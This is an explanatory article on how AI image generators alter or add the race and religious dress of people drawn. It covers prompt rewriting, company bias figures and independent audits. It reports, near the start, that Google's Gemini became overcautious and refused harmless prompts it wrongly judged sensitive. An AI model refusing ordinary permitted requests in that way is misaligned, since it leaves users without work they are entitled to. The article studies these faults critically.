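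Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that users around the world who asked for football players or someone walking a dog wouldn't see just one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

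These are different faults, although a user might not notice. Someone who asked for a white veterinarian and got a refusal, then asked for a Viking and got a Black one, could reasonably conclude that Google had told Gemini not to draw white people. Raghavan says Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. His account of the two faults makes that plausible, but he offers no test results or internal instructions to support it.

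OpenAI's firefighter rule has the first fault. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't name a race, so a rule that applies whenever no race is named treats it like "a person walking a dog". To tell the two apart, the system has to judge what the rest of the prompt implies. In the instructions that users quoted for DALL·E 3, the only guidance for this judgement is the phrase "grounded in reality", and the rest is left to the language model.

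Raghavan doesn't say what "tuned" means. Google could have trained the model differently, or it could have given the language model an instruction about whom to describe, as OpenAI had. He stresses that the Gemini app is separate from Google's underlying models, and that the feature was built on an image model called Imagen 2. This suggests that Google put an instruction in the app, but he doesn't confirm it.

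### What OpenAI measured in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) has the most detailed figures on race that any of the three companies has provided in these documents. OpenAI ran underspecified prompts such as "a doctor", "a happy person" and "three construction workers" through both the new generator and DALL·E 3, and sorted the people by apparent race:

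| | White | Black | East Asian | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, individuals | 90% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, individuals | 67% | 19% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| DALL·E 3, groups | 81% | 3% | 13% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, groups | 64% | 21% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

OpenAI concluded that the new generator was less biased on all its metrics. One metric, the share of prompts for individuals that gave more than one race in twenty tries, rose from 52% to 85%. Another, Shannon entropy, rose from 0.13 to 0.36 on a scale where 0 means everyone belongs to one group and 1 means all the groups are equally common.

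The measure of overall spread improved even though some groups became a smaller share of the people drawn. Most of the change came from a rise in the number of Black people. East Asians fell from 7% to 2%, and the three Asian groups together fell from 7% to 4%, though well over half of the world's people live in Asia.

The DALL·E 3 figures are surprising because OpenAI counted 90% of the people as white, when about a third should have been if ChatGPT had been giving each person one of six descents with equal probability. The test apparently went through ChatGPT, since a footnote discusses prompts that never led ChatGPT to call DALL·E 3, so the diversity instructions should have applied if they still existed. OpenAI may have dropped or softened them by then, which would fit jolewilliampeterson's complaint from October 2024 that 95% of the people were white. It's also possible that the instructions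 were still there and the pictures didn't follow them, as the developer with the farm family had noticed when DALL·E 3 showed little of the diversity in the revised prompt. OpenAI doesn't comment on the discrepancy.

OpenAI's findings about gender also seem to conflict. In 2023 it found that DALL·E 3 drew mostly women, and in 2025 it found that 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were men. The first finding comes from pictures that early users requested, and the second from OpenAI's own test prompts, which included occupations. Both may be right, since a company can get very different results for the same model depending on which prompts it tests.

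OpenAI also tested for the kind of mistake that had embarrassed Google. It used prompts whose context settles who should appear, such as "The founding fathers", and counted how often the people drawn matched what it expected. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and the new generator 97%. OpenAI says this saturates the test, meaning it can't show much further improvement. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, and the only other example it gives is "A stereotypical Indian person", for which a matching image might be a stereotype.

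*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models. If one image in a thousand came from a prompt of this kind, and the newer models did no better than the 2025 model's 3% error rate, they would produce 90,000 wrong pictures a week.

According to the addendum, OpenAI planned to get a better mix by putting more diverse examples into the later stages of training, whereas in 2023 it had relied on rewriting prompts. It denied that there was a single "correct" balance of race or gender. For underspecified prompts, it eventually aimed to produce pictures "more localized to any one user's particular location". Adobe's customers had been complaining about a similar rule.

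### The 2026 documents

OpenAI has since released three more versions of its image generator. The system cards for the two 2026 versions don't report whether OpenAI got closer to that goal. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, describes a thinking mode that can search the web and turn "a basic prompt" into a well-researched picture. That sounds like a more powerful form of prompt rewriting. A system that looks up medieval Norway before drawing a fisherman there might well make fewer historical mistakes, but it also has more chances to fill in details the user left open. The card has no figures on the people the system draws, with or without the thinking mode.

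OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) also has nothing corresponding to the 2025 tables on race, gender and skin tone, or to the test with the founding fathers. It has pages of results on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, in categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. OpenAI's cards therefore don't show whether the newer models do better or worse than the 2025 one on the earlier tests.

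The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), from Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, recommends the model for everything "from complex infographics to historically accurate scenes". Less than two years earlier, Gemini had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as people of color. Google DeepMind had people compare the model's pictures with those of its rivals in categories that include text, style, charts and the editing of characters. No category covers what kinds of people the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify this. One covers educational facts, but historical scenes have no separate score.

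Google DeepMind makes the same promise in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026), again without figures on the people in the pictures. Both cards list an automatic rating for diversity, but it covers the diversity of styles in "non-natural" images. In November Google moved its Pics app to a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as less likely to make edits that nobody asked for. That could help people whose characters change race during an edit, though the claim is about edits in general.

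For someone trying to explain an unexpected picture, the biggest omission is the rule for when a system intervenes. OpenAI's firefighter and Raghavan's dog walker are easy cases, but none of these documents explains what a system should do with a dwarf, or with a Viking in a video game. They also omit the exact instructions and the dates on which those changed, so a user can't tell whether a complaint from last year still applies. OpenAI scored ChatGPT in 2023 on adding traits to the prompts that needed them, but gave no separate figure for how often ChatGPT added them to prompts that didn't.

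Religious dress is missing from the companies' accounts. OpenAI's 2025 tables sort people by gender, race and skin tone, so a man in a turban that nobody asked for would count only as, for example, an Indian man with medium skin, and might improve the diversity score. An Adobe customer, one of the few people to raise the subject with a company, wrote in the thread about Vikings that requests for Indian images usually produced Muslims and Arabs in front of Islamic buildings, and that only a small percentage of people in India wear turbans.

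## What audits of public image services counted

The companies' newest documents have no figures on whom their models draw, so recent numbers have to come from outsiders, usually through audits. An auditor sends a fixed set of prompts to a live service many times, keeps every picture and counts who appears. This avoids the main weakness of forum complaints, which leave out the unremarkable pictures that nobody posts.

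Audits also work better when the service has no information about the person asking. The April 2026 test in Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* used a new ChatGPT account with memory and personalization switched off, and a separate chat for each prompt. It produced only 22 pictures, which is enough to give examples but too few to estimate rates.

If an image service returns its revised prompts, an auditor can separate what the rewriting step added from what the image model drew by default. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, could do this for OpenAI and Google, which return revised prompts to developers but don't show them on their websites. The team had also planned to include xAI, which makes Grok, but the company stopped giving access to revised prompts.

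### The effect of "a group of"

In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, an article for the Brookings Institution, tested DALL·E 3 with prompts about wealth and success. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the revised prompt described "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" outside a mansion. When they asked for "rich people", it described a ballroom with chandeliers and champagne, and didn't mention diversity. The ten pictures from the shorter prompt showed little of it. (Occasionally that prompt produced scenery with no people at all.)

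Even with "diverse" in the revised prompt, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a mix of skin tones, and people of Asian ancestry were scarce. When OpenAI scored its rewriting step in 2023, it checked only the text, so it would have missed this.

The prompt "A successful person" produced 20 pictures, all of young white men. The language model's revised prompts described tailored suits and office towers in detail, but none specified an ethnicity, a gender or an age, so those came from the image model. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but a service that drew white men 86% of the time would draw 20 in a row only about 5% of the time.

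The phrase "a group of" seems to have been the trigger, but it is a poor guide to whether a mix of ethnicities makes sense. A rule like this adds no variety to "a successful person", where it would fit the prompt, and could easily add it to "a group of samurai". The same service can over-correct or under-correct depending on how the user phrases the prompt.

OpenAI had probably relaxed its DALL·E 3 instructions on ethnicity for images of individuals by spring 2024. Both versions of the instructions that users had posted told ChatGPT to give each person's descent. *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* tested the system soon after its launch with prompts for an image of a man, a woman or a person, and found an ethnicity in 66% of the revised prompts. By spring 2024, none of the revised prompts for a successful person gave one. The change would explain why OpenAI's own test in 2025 found that 90% of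 the individuals DALL·E 3 drew were white.

### 2,800 pictures from DALL·E 3

*Unveiling Bias*, a larger audit from Fordham University in 2025, complicates that account. Cordero, Zhao and colleagues used DALL·E 3's programming interface to request 100 pictures for each of 28 prompts about occupations, activities and character traits. One researcher labelled the race and gender of everyone in the pictures. Of these people, 47% were white, 22% Asian, 11% Middle Eastern, 7% Black and 6% Latino. The researcher couldn't determine the race of the remaining 7%.

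The average hides enormous differences between prompts:

| Person in the prompt | White share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Dancing | 5% |
| Doctor | 27% |
| Nurse | 29% |
| In a corporate meeting | 39% |
| Friendly | 56% |
| Criminal | 68% |
| Dishonest | 74% |
| Unethical | 92% |
| Corrupt | 93% |

DALL·E 3 drew a far smaller share of nurses as white than the roughly 80% in the American figures Cordero and colleagues used for comparison. The people it drew as corrupt were nearly all white and all male. A Firefly user had complained of the same pattern.

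Cordero and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had set up the system to avoid harmful stereotypes. The language model may add an ethnicity to a prompt for a nurse or a dancer but avoid writing "a corrupt Hispanic man". The image model would then fall back on its default, as it did with the successful person. The revised prompts could test this explanation, but Cordero and colleagues analysed only the pictures. They also suggest that the image model may have learned the association by itself, because films and news so often show white men as crooked politicians and businessmen.

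The published tables contain mistakes. The racial figures for maids and mechanics are identical, and those for construction workers add up to less than 92%. The contrast between 5% and 93% is too large for such errors to erase, but differences of a few points aren't worth interpreting.

The 47% white figure is also hard to reconcile with the 90% that OpenAI reported for the same model. Another audit, *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), came closer to OpenAI's figure. It counted 177 Asian people or other people of color among the 1,612 people that DALL-E drew for science and technology jobs, about 11%. The prompts differed, and the dates may have too. Fordham also used the programming interface, which sometimes had different safeguards from ChatGPT. A figure for the share of white people in DALL·E 3's pictures therefore applies only to particular prompts,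 a particular date and a particular means of access.

### The language of the prompt

Jun's test was mainly about language. She used GPT-4 to translate her three prompts from English into Korean, Mandarin, Burmese, Armenian and Zulu, and requested 20 pictures for each prompt in each of the six languages, 360 in all. ChatGPT put the revised prompt in each picture's file name, so she could read what the image model had received.

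Every revised prompt was in English, but the language of the original prompt still affected who the revised one described. Prompts in Zulu led to an African person more than half the time, compared with about 20% for prompts in English. Prompts in Burmese often led to a Burmese person. With 60 pictures per language, the gap between Zulu and English is too wide to be due to chance.

The language model may have used the prompt's language to infer where the user lived, much as Firefly uses location. If so, it did this inconsistently, because none of the revised versions of Korean-language prompts mentioned a Korean person.

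Models without a translation step can draw people of Indian appearance, some in religious dress, even when the user didn't ask for a person and no qualifier was injected. *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages* (2024) describes a Punjabi prompt for a swan, for which Stable Diffusion drew three men in turbans. AltDiffusion, another image model, drew a couple, and the man wore a turban. Prompts in Sanskrit led Stable Diffusion to draw Indian gods. A likely explanation is that the text encoder, which learned mostly from English captions, links the script to India but doesn't link the word for "swan" to the bird.

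DALL·E 3 drew what the prompts described, though for some languages ChatGPT recognized the script and made up a scene from the associated culture. Jun also found that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL often produced landscapes from her non-English prompts. Stable Diffusion XL produced what looked like carpet patterns for "an image of a person" in Armenian.

The effect also occurs with languages that are common in training data. FLUX, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, drew 35 people of color in the 819 pictures that *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description* examined. Of those 35 people, 33 came from English prompts and 2 from German ones. DALL-E drew far fewer non-Asian people of color, split evenly between the two languages.

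Urman and colleagues studied the rewriting step on a much larger scale. They wrote 280 short English prompts for everyday situations, such as "a living room", then produced versions for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They sent all 8,960 prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and compared the revised prompts. They tested Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 in March and April 2026.

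Their first measure uses a language model that turns each revised prompt into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists:

$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{no place}}, e_{\text{place}})$$

Here $e_{\text{no place}}$ is the list for the revised version of the plain English prompt, and $e_{\text{place}}$ is the list for the version with a place. A score of 0 means that adding the place made no measurable difference. The United States had the lowest scores, between 0.21 and 0.31 depending on the service, so a scene with no stated place is closest to an American one. The highest score, 0.47, was for prompts about Finland written in Finnish.

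A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a Finnish scene should differ from an American one. The repetition of the same few words is more telling. In the Swiss and Nordic versions, 77 to 96% of revised prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, whatever the topic. Revised prompts for Finland included snow and birch trees even when the topic was advertising or politics, and those for Egypt included pyramids and hieroglyphs.

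Urman and colleagues tested whether the added words changed the pictures by giving the original and revised prompts from GPT Image 1.5 to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. They limited this test to English prompts about four countries. Kangaroos became typical of pictures of Australia, and pubs of pictures of the United Kingdom, only with the revised prompts. India was partly an exception, because the models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, while the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Stereotypes in a picture of India may therefore come from both the image model and the rewriting.

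This audit measured cultural details, not people's ethnicity. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that DALL·E 3's revised prompts added words including "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". Image generators also no longer always translate prompts into English. Of the revised prompts that Urman and colleagues received from GPT Image 1.5, 52.6% were in other languages.

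### Firefly and the old white man

An underspecified prompt can reveal a skewed default, but an auditor needs prompts that settle who should appear to find clear cases of demographic substitution. In March 2024, weeks after Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people, the technology editor of the news site Semafor tried similar prompts on Firefly. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported images of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the American constitutional convention of 1787.

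Albergotti's most informative prompt was for a comic book character of an old white man. It produced one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. A Firefly customer drawing a comic had complained of almost the same result the previous May. According to an Adobe employee, the location rule didn't apply when a prompt named an ethnicity, so either that exception failed or something else was adding variety.

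Adobe replied that Firefly wasn't meant for photorealistic pictures of real or historical events, that these images were "inadvertently off base", and that it could fix such problems by retraining the model or adjusting filters. That reply doesn't address the comic book character, who was neither photorealistic nor historical. Albergotti didn't report how many pictures he made, so his test shows that Firefly could make these mistakes but not how often it did.

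A 2025 benchmark called DivBench supplies some of the missing counts. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, made 100 pictures for each of 60 prompts with nine image generators, including Firefly, DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3. Twenty prompts left race and gender open ("farmer"), twenty implied a gender ("pope") and twenty implied a race ("samurai"). They scored the results in two ways:

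$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels in the pictures}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels that should appear}}$$

A generator loses precision when it adds a trait that doesn't belong, such as by drawing some samurai as African, and loses recall when it leaves out variety that the prompt allows, such as by drawing every farmer as white. Nearly every generator had high precision. Firefly was the exception, but it also had the highest recall, because it was the only one that drew a wide range of people when the prompt allowed it. The scores combine race and gender, so Firefly's lower precision may partly come from drawing popes as women.

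Some of the answers in DivBench are debatable. The prompts that are supposed to imply a race include "Olympic medal winner", who could be of any race, and "Roman legionary", though Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria. A generator could therefore lose points for a historically accurate picture of a North African legionary.

No generator can get full marks for accuracy and variety on the same prompt, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove. Suppose a prompt has $k$ possible groups and one correct answer, and the generator draws the correct group a fraction $a$ of the time. Its pictures are most varied if it divides the rest evenly among the other groups. On a scale where 1 means that all groups are equally common, variety can then be at most

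$$g_k(a) = -\frac{1-a}{\log k}\log\frac{1-a}{k-1} - \frac{a\log a}{\log k}$$

With four groups, a generator that draws the correct group 90% of the time can score at most 0.31 for variety, and one that is always correct scores 0. A company can still offer both accurate samurai and varied farmers, because those are different prompts, but it is hard to tell which prompts call for accuracy and which call for variety.

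Friedrich and colleagues found that Llama 3 was fairly good at choosing which genders and races suited a prompt. Adding its choices to prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave better precision and recall than either Firefly or Stable Diffusion 3.5 without the additions. Adding traits at random, whatever the prompt, lowered precision.

### Has substitution become rarer?

By 2026, the clearest finding about plain prompts was that they produced little variety in the people drawn. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) in late January. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic", and each model made 400 pictures per prompt. DeepFace, a program that estimates race, gender and age from faces, labelled 97% of the people from OpenAI's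 model and 96% of those from Google's as white. It labelled nobody in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, and 38 people as Black and 6 as Asian in OpenAI's.

Neither company seems to have been adding many ethnicities, at least to prompts this simple. OpenAI's 2022 weights or the list of descents that users later quoted could have produced these figures only if the added words had almost no effect on the images.

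Wording still greatly affected the gender of the people drawn. OpenAI's model drew men for 99% of the "human being" pictures but women for 72.5% of the "someone" pictures. Google's drew mostly women for all four prompts.

OpenAI's 2025 figure for GPT-4o was much lower, at 67%. That doesn't prove the later model draws white people more often, because OpenAI's prompts included professions, which may well produce ethnicities that the prompt "a person" doesn't.

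Substitution has probably become rarer at OpenAI and Google since early 2024. The evidence is Balestrio's results, the high precision of DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3 in DivBench, and GPT-4o's improved score in OpenAI's founding-fathers test. This evidence is indirect because none of these audits repeated Semafor's prompts on newer versions of the same systems. There is less reason to think Firefly has improved, since DivBench still found the problem there in 2025 and customers were still complaining in 2026. Huang and colleagues tested Midjourney, and Jun did so briefly, but neither measured how often it replaced an ethnicity that the prompt had determined.

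Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI already has a newer version than the one Balestrio tested, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6. The page's short description of the card mentions capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but not the range of people the model draws.

### Judging race from a generated face

Every count of this kind relies on a human rater or a program to label the race of each generated person. There is no real person to ask, so the label records only how the rater perceived the face or how the program classified it.

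The choice of categories can change the result substantially. The 2020 US census counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white. Under that definition, the white share in the Fordham audit would rise from 47% to about 58%. DivBench included "sheikha" among its prompts, but its only categories were African, East Asian, Indian and Western, none of which suits a sheikha.

Programs that classify faces are trained mostly on photographs of real people, and auditors don't always check how well they work on generated faces. Gupta and Brown, who also used DeepFace, compared its gender labels with a person's for 50 pictures but didn't check its race labels. The gender labels matched in 48 pictures. FairFace, a similar program, had trouble with Indian and Latino faces in Wei and colleagues' audit.

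Classifier errors matter most when substitution is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pictures of Vikings show the wrong ethnicity, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the other 970. It would wrongly flag about 48 pictures, more than the 30 real mistakes. Some of the 3% by which GPT-4o missed a perfect score in OpenAI's founding-fathers test could also be classifier errors.

Measuring skin colour avoids racial categories but has other problems. Balestrio adjusted each picture for its lighting, masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, grouped the remaining pixels by colour, and matched the dominant colours to standard scales, including the Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI. For the prompt "a person", 71% of the people drawn by Google's model were type III or IV, compared with 6% of those drawn by OpenAI's. DeepFace, which had labelled nearly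 all of both groups white, may have missed some Latino, Indian or Middle Eastern people, but Balestrio noticed that the women often had blush and warm-toned makeup, which changes the measured colour.

Race figures can also hide a gap in skin tone. OpenAI's 2025 tables list 19% of the individuals GPT-4o drew as Black, but only 12% as dark-skinned and none as very dark-skinned.

It is unclear what the label means when the picture is a drawing. Balestrio added "photorealistic" to every prompt partly to avoid illustrations and stylized characters, and the software found a face in every picture. But leaving out drawings can change who gets counted. In Jun's test, DALL·E 3's revised prompts specified more photographs of women and more illustrations of men.

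A classifier has no category for a painted dwarf in torchlight or an elf with blue skin. If it returns a label, it has to pick the nearest human one, perhaps because of the colour of the light. People have trouble with such pictures too, since two raters may read a blue-skinned elf's features, hair and jewellery differently when deciding whether it looks South Asian.

For these figures, a revised prompt is more useful than a face because an auditor can count how often "South Asian" appears next to "elf" without judging the picture. But the image model may not have followed the prompt, and Baum and Villasenor's supposedly diverse groups are a reason to check. An audit of fantasy characters would therefore also need several people to label each picture separately, with "can't tell" as an option, and would have to report how often they disagreed.

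## How religious dress is added or removed

In December 2023 a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that more than half of the characters in their DALL·E 3 pictures wore hijabs. The example in the thread, *DALLE3 highly biases characters wearing hijabs?*, is a prompt for a smiling woman in a grocery checkout line sharing a story of "survival and triumph". The prompt doesn't mention her religion, ethnicity or clothes.

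OpenAI doesn't seem to have asked for headscarves either. The instructions that users quoted for DALL·E 3 cover descent and gender, not religion. One of the two versions in *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* limits the language model to attributes that describe people's "physical form", which would rule out a scarf.

### From "Middle-Eastern" to a headscarf

The likely explanation has two steps. First, the rewriting step adds a descent, such as "Middle-Eastern", to a prompt that didn't specify one. Then the image model draws a headscarf, because many training pictures with similar captions showed women wearing one. A link that a model learns from its training data between a word and what it draws is called a *learned association*.

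Only the first step is documented. The revised prompt about children making pizza contains "a Middle-Eastern girl" but doesn't mention her clothing, so it is an inference that the image model then adds the scarf. The developer with the checkout picture posted the original prompt but not the revised one.

The replies in the hijab thread fit the explanation fairly well. One user found that the hijabs disappeared if the prompt named any race other than Middle Eastern, and that even a minor cultural detail usually removed them. If the prompt already gives a race, the rewriting step doesn't need to add one. The same user complained that nobody was adding nuns for the sake of diversity. This also fits, since no descent on the quoted list is strongly linked to nuns' habits, and adding "Caucasian" to many prompts would produce few nuns.

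The developer's estimate of "more than half" is harder to explain. If the six listed descents were equally likely, only a sixth of the characters would be Middle Eastern. Even if all the Middle Eastern and South Asian characters wore hijabs, they would make up only a third of the total. The developer may have overestimated, or the language model may have written "Middle-Eastern" much more often than one time in six. In Cordero and colleagues' later audit, 11% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were Middle Eastern, so any preference that strong had apparently disappeared by then.

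The headscarf may also have come partly from the story in the prompt, since a woman with a tale of survival sounds a bit like a refugee in a news photograph. Get The Trolls Out's *The Impact of AI-Generated Content on Religious Stereotypes and Discrimination* tested another generator, DeepAI, with a prompt for migrants crossing the border into Europe. The picture showed a long line of brown people in a desert, including a girl in a pink and orange hijab. The prompt didn't mention religion or clothing, but the word "migrants" may have been enough to produce the hijab.

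A developer who can see the revised prompt can often tell these explanations apart. If the prompt contains "hijab", the language model added the word. If it contains only "Middle-Eastern", the image model added the scarf, and if it contains neither, the scarf probably came from the rest of the scene. Checking fifty such prompts would give a much more reliable answer than checking one.

### When the user supplies the ethnicity

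Image generators can add religious dress when the user names only an ethnicity. TechRadar's *Generative AI bias may be far worse than we thought* reports that TechCrunch tried the prompt "Indian men" on Meta's AI chatbot in 2024, and that three or four out of every five men in the images wore turbans. For comparison, Sikhs made up about 3.4% of Delhi's population at the 2011 census.

The men were Indian, as requested, but the turbans are still demographic substitution because neither the prompt nor its context suggested religious dress. VentureBeat's *Meta’s image generator has a problem with some mixed-race couples and friends* relays a similar finding from The Verge. Meta's tool sometimes added a sari or a bindi (a forehead mark that many Hindu women wear) without being asked. It also dressed a bride in what looked like a cross between a Chinese qipao and a Japanese kimono, which doesn't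 suggest that the tool had careful instructions about culture.

Meta may have rewritten these prompts, so the clothes might have come from added words. This is less likely with Stable Diffusion, which normally runs without a rewriting step. *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages*, the study in which a Punjabi request for a swan produced men in turbans, also found that prompts in Kashmiri, Sindhi and Urdu written in Arabic script produced men in Muslim caps, women in burqas or niqabs (veils that cover the face), and mosques. The script alone was enough to produce these images, without "Muslim" or "Middle-Eastern" in the prompt.

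### Traditional dress in 208 countries

The most useful numbers on clothing come from *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, in which Abdulkareem Alsudais tested DALL·E 3. In February 2025 Alsudais requested two pictures for each of 208 countries, one of a couple cooking at home and one of a group of people playing soccer in a public park. (A 209th country, South Sudan, is missing because prompts that named it set off OpenAI's safety flags.) Alsudais labelled these images and an earlier batch covering 114 countries by hand, 644 images in all.

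| 2025 pictures | Cooking | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in traditional dress | 110 of 208 (52.88%) | 57 of 208 (27.4%) |
| Someone playing in unsuitable clothes | Not assessed | 36 of 208 (17.31%) |
| "Traditional" in the revised prompt | 88.46% | 4.33% |

Of the soccer pictures for the Middle East and North Africa, 81% showed someone in traditional dress, and 52% showed someone playing in clothes impractical for the game. Sub-Saharan Africa had the next highest share of traditional dress, at 34%, and North America had none. The earlier batch, from June 2024, had much the same pattern.

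The two scenes are informative because the rewriting step treated them very differently. Only nine of the revised soccer prompts contained "traditional", yet 57 pictures included traditional clothes, so at least 48 pictures showed them without the word in the prompt. This is decent evidence that the image model learned to associate such clothes with the country or people named in the prompt.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because a prompt can specify traditional clothes in different words. One revised prompt described the players as dressed for the sport but "also reflecting their cultural context", and the clothes in the resulting picture counted as both traditional and impractical.

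When revising prompts about cooking, the language model sometimes specified the clothes. When the original prompt named Saudi Arabia, the revised one described "a Middle-Eastern couple, wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire", preparing a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns. So the rewriting step can add both the descent and the clothes, which the image model then only has to draw. The 88% figure doesn't measure how often this happened, because "traditional" could describe just the food or the kitchen.

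Alsudais's study is limited evidence about hijabs because it counted all traditional dress, religious or not, and every prompt named a country, which the checkout prompt did not. The study makes it more plausible that a word for a people leads a generator to add a headscarf, but it can't show how often "Middle-Eastern" did so in ordinary requests.

A service that makes several pictures and automatically keeps the one that best matches the prompt might make the problem worse. Alsudais also had three models score how well the pictures matched their prompts, and in the cooking scene all three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress. Scores from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 85.3 for those pictures and 76.4 for the rest. There was no consistent difference in the soccer scene.

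### Cowherds, kimonos and a teacher in Tel Aviv

Adobe's Firefly favours ethnicities common in the user's region, and customers have complained that it also adds traditional regional clothes. In the thread *Regional bias in images* (gino349578368ax4, 2024), a Swiss user tried to make pictures of stand-up comedians and got people dressed like cowherds. A user in Japan kept getting clothes from the Edo period, which ended in 1868, and said that no one there wears a kimono in daily life. Another customer got traditional Peruvian costumes despite using detailed prompts and reference pictures.

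Adobe's location rule may be meant to add some local clothing, but presumably not to dress comedians as cowherds. That probably happens because the training data links "Swiss" to picture-book Switzerland. Cowherds' clothes and kimonos aren't specifically Muslim, or usually religious at all, so the hijab on the shopper may come from the same general fault. It attracts more attention because of what a hijab means to people.

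In August 2024 another Firefly user asked for a back-to-school picture of "a teacher in Israel". Most of the results seemed to show a Muslim country, and changing "Israel" to "Tel Aviv" didn't help. The user then tried "an Israeli teacher in classroom" and got a Muslim teacher with Arabic on the blackboard. When the user added "in Hebrew", all the writing was still in Arabic. Asking for a teacher with an Israeli flag worked better, though one of those pictures had a mosque in the background.

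Any one of the early pictures could have been accurate, because Israel has many Muslim teachers and many schools that teach in Arabic. But the results hardly changed as the prompt became more specific, and Arabic is wrong when the user has asked for Hebrew. The user didn't say where the requests came from, so it's unclear whether the location rule affected the results. Firefly may instead have linked Israel to a generic Middle East, and it may not have been able to draw Hebrew letters.

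A forum volunteer advised naming the region, culture or race in the prompt, but acknowledged that the user was already doing this. A few days later, a customer in Turkey had the same trouble and kept getting people who looked Arab, even after asking for Europeans. The customer reminded Adobe that Turkey is not the United Arab Emirates.

### Religion and violence

Religious dress can also appear because of an association with a character trait. Abrar and colleagues (2025), in *Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models*, tested this with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 in a study that used about 400 prompts across text and image tasks. Their image prompts included the terms "terrorist", "violent", "selfish" and "disrespectful of women". They asked for people associated with a religion and had the generator name that religion in its description, because they didn't think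 they could reliably judge a person's religion from a picture.

For each adjective, the researchers kept generating pictures with each model until they had 50 that they considered biased. This is a sensible way to collect examples, but it doesn't measure how common the bias is, because a generator that needed 60 tries and one that needed 600 would both end up with 50. The prompts also asked for religion, so the test shows which religion a model associates with a bad trait when the prompt requires one. It doesn't measure how often a hijab or a turban appears when the prompt doesn't mention religion, such as a request for a picture of someone buying groceries.

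Image generators can muddle religious and cultural associations. For the prompt "religious terrorist", Stable Diffusion 3 drew a single figure with traditional Middle Eastern clothes, a Christian cross and a weapon.

The Indian fact-checking site BOOM tested the association by giving Grok existing pictures and asking it to remove someone. BOOM's *Grok’s Terrorist Test* reports that when asked to remove a "potential terrorist" from a photo of two men on a train, Grok erased the one with a beard and skull cap and left the one in saffron robes, a colour associated with Hinduism. In a picture taken on a bus, Grok removed a woman in a burqa.

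BOOM also used a thumbnail from a televised debate between the lyricist Javed Akhtar and the Islamic scholar Mufti Shamail Nadwi. Both have names common among Muslims, but only Nadwi had a beard and a skull cap, and Grok removed him. This suggests visible signs of religion mattered more than names, although this is only one picture and the two men differ in other ways. The prompt presupposed that someone in the picture was a terrorist, so the only good response was to refuse.

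### Tools that take the hijab off

Other tools remove religious dress. Mahwish Moazzam, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uploaded photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image-generation and headshot services. Moazzam (2026) reported in *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a March letter to the newspaper Dawn, that 22 of them removed the hijab entirely and replaced it with generated hair. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes leaving part of the scarf or distorting it. The users hadn't asked for this change, and the services offered no way to prevent it.

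This could easily have the same kind of cause as the checkout picture, though the effect is the opposite. A professional headshot tool has probably learned from many portraits of people with uncovered heads. If it redraws the whole person instead of just changing the background, it may give her visible hair, as in most of those portraits. Moazzam likewise suspects that the training data contained too few women in hijabs. The same model could add a scarf to an imaginary "Middle-Eastern woman" and remove one from a real woman who wants a "professional headshot".

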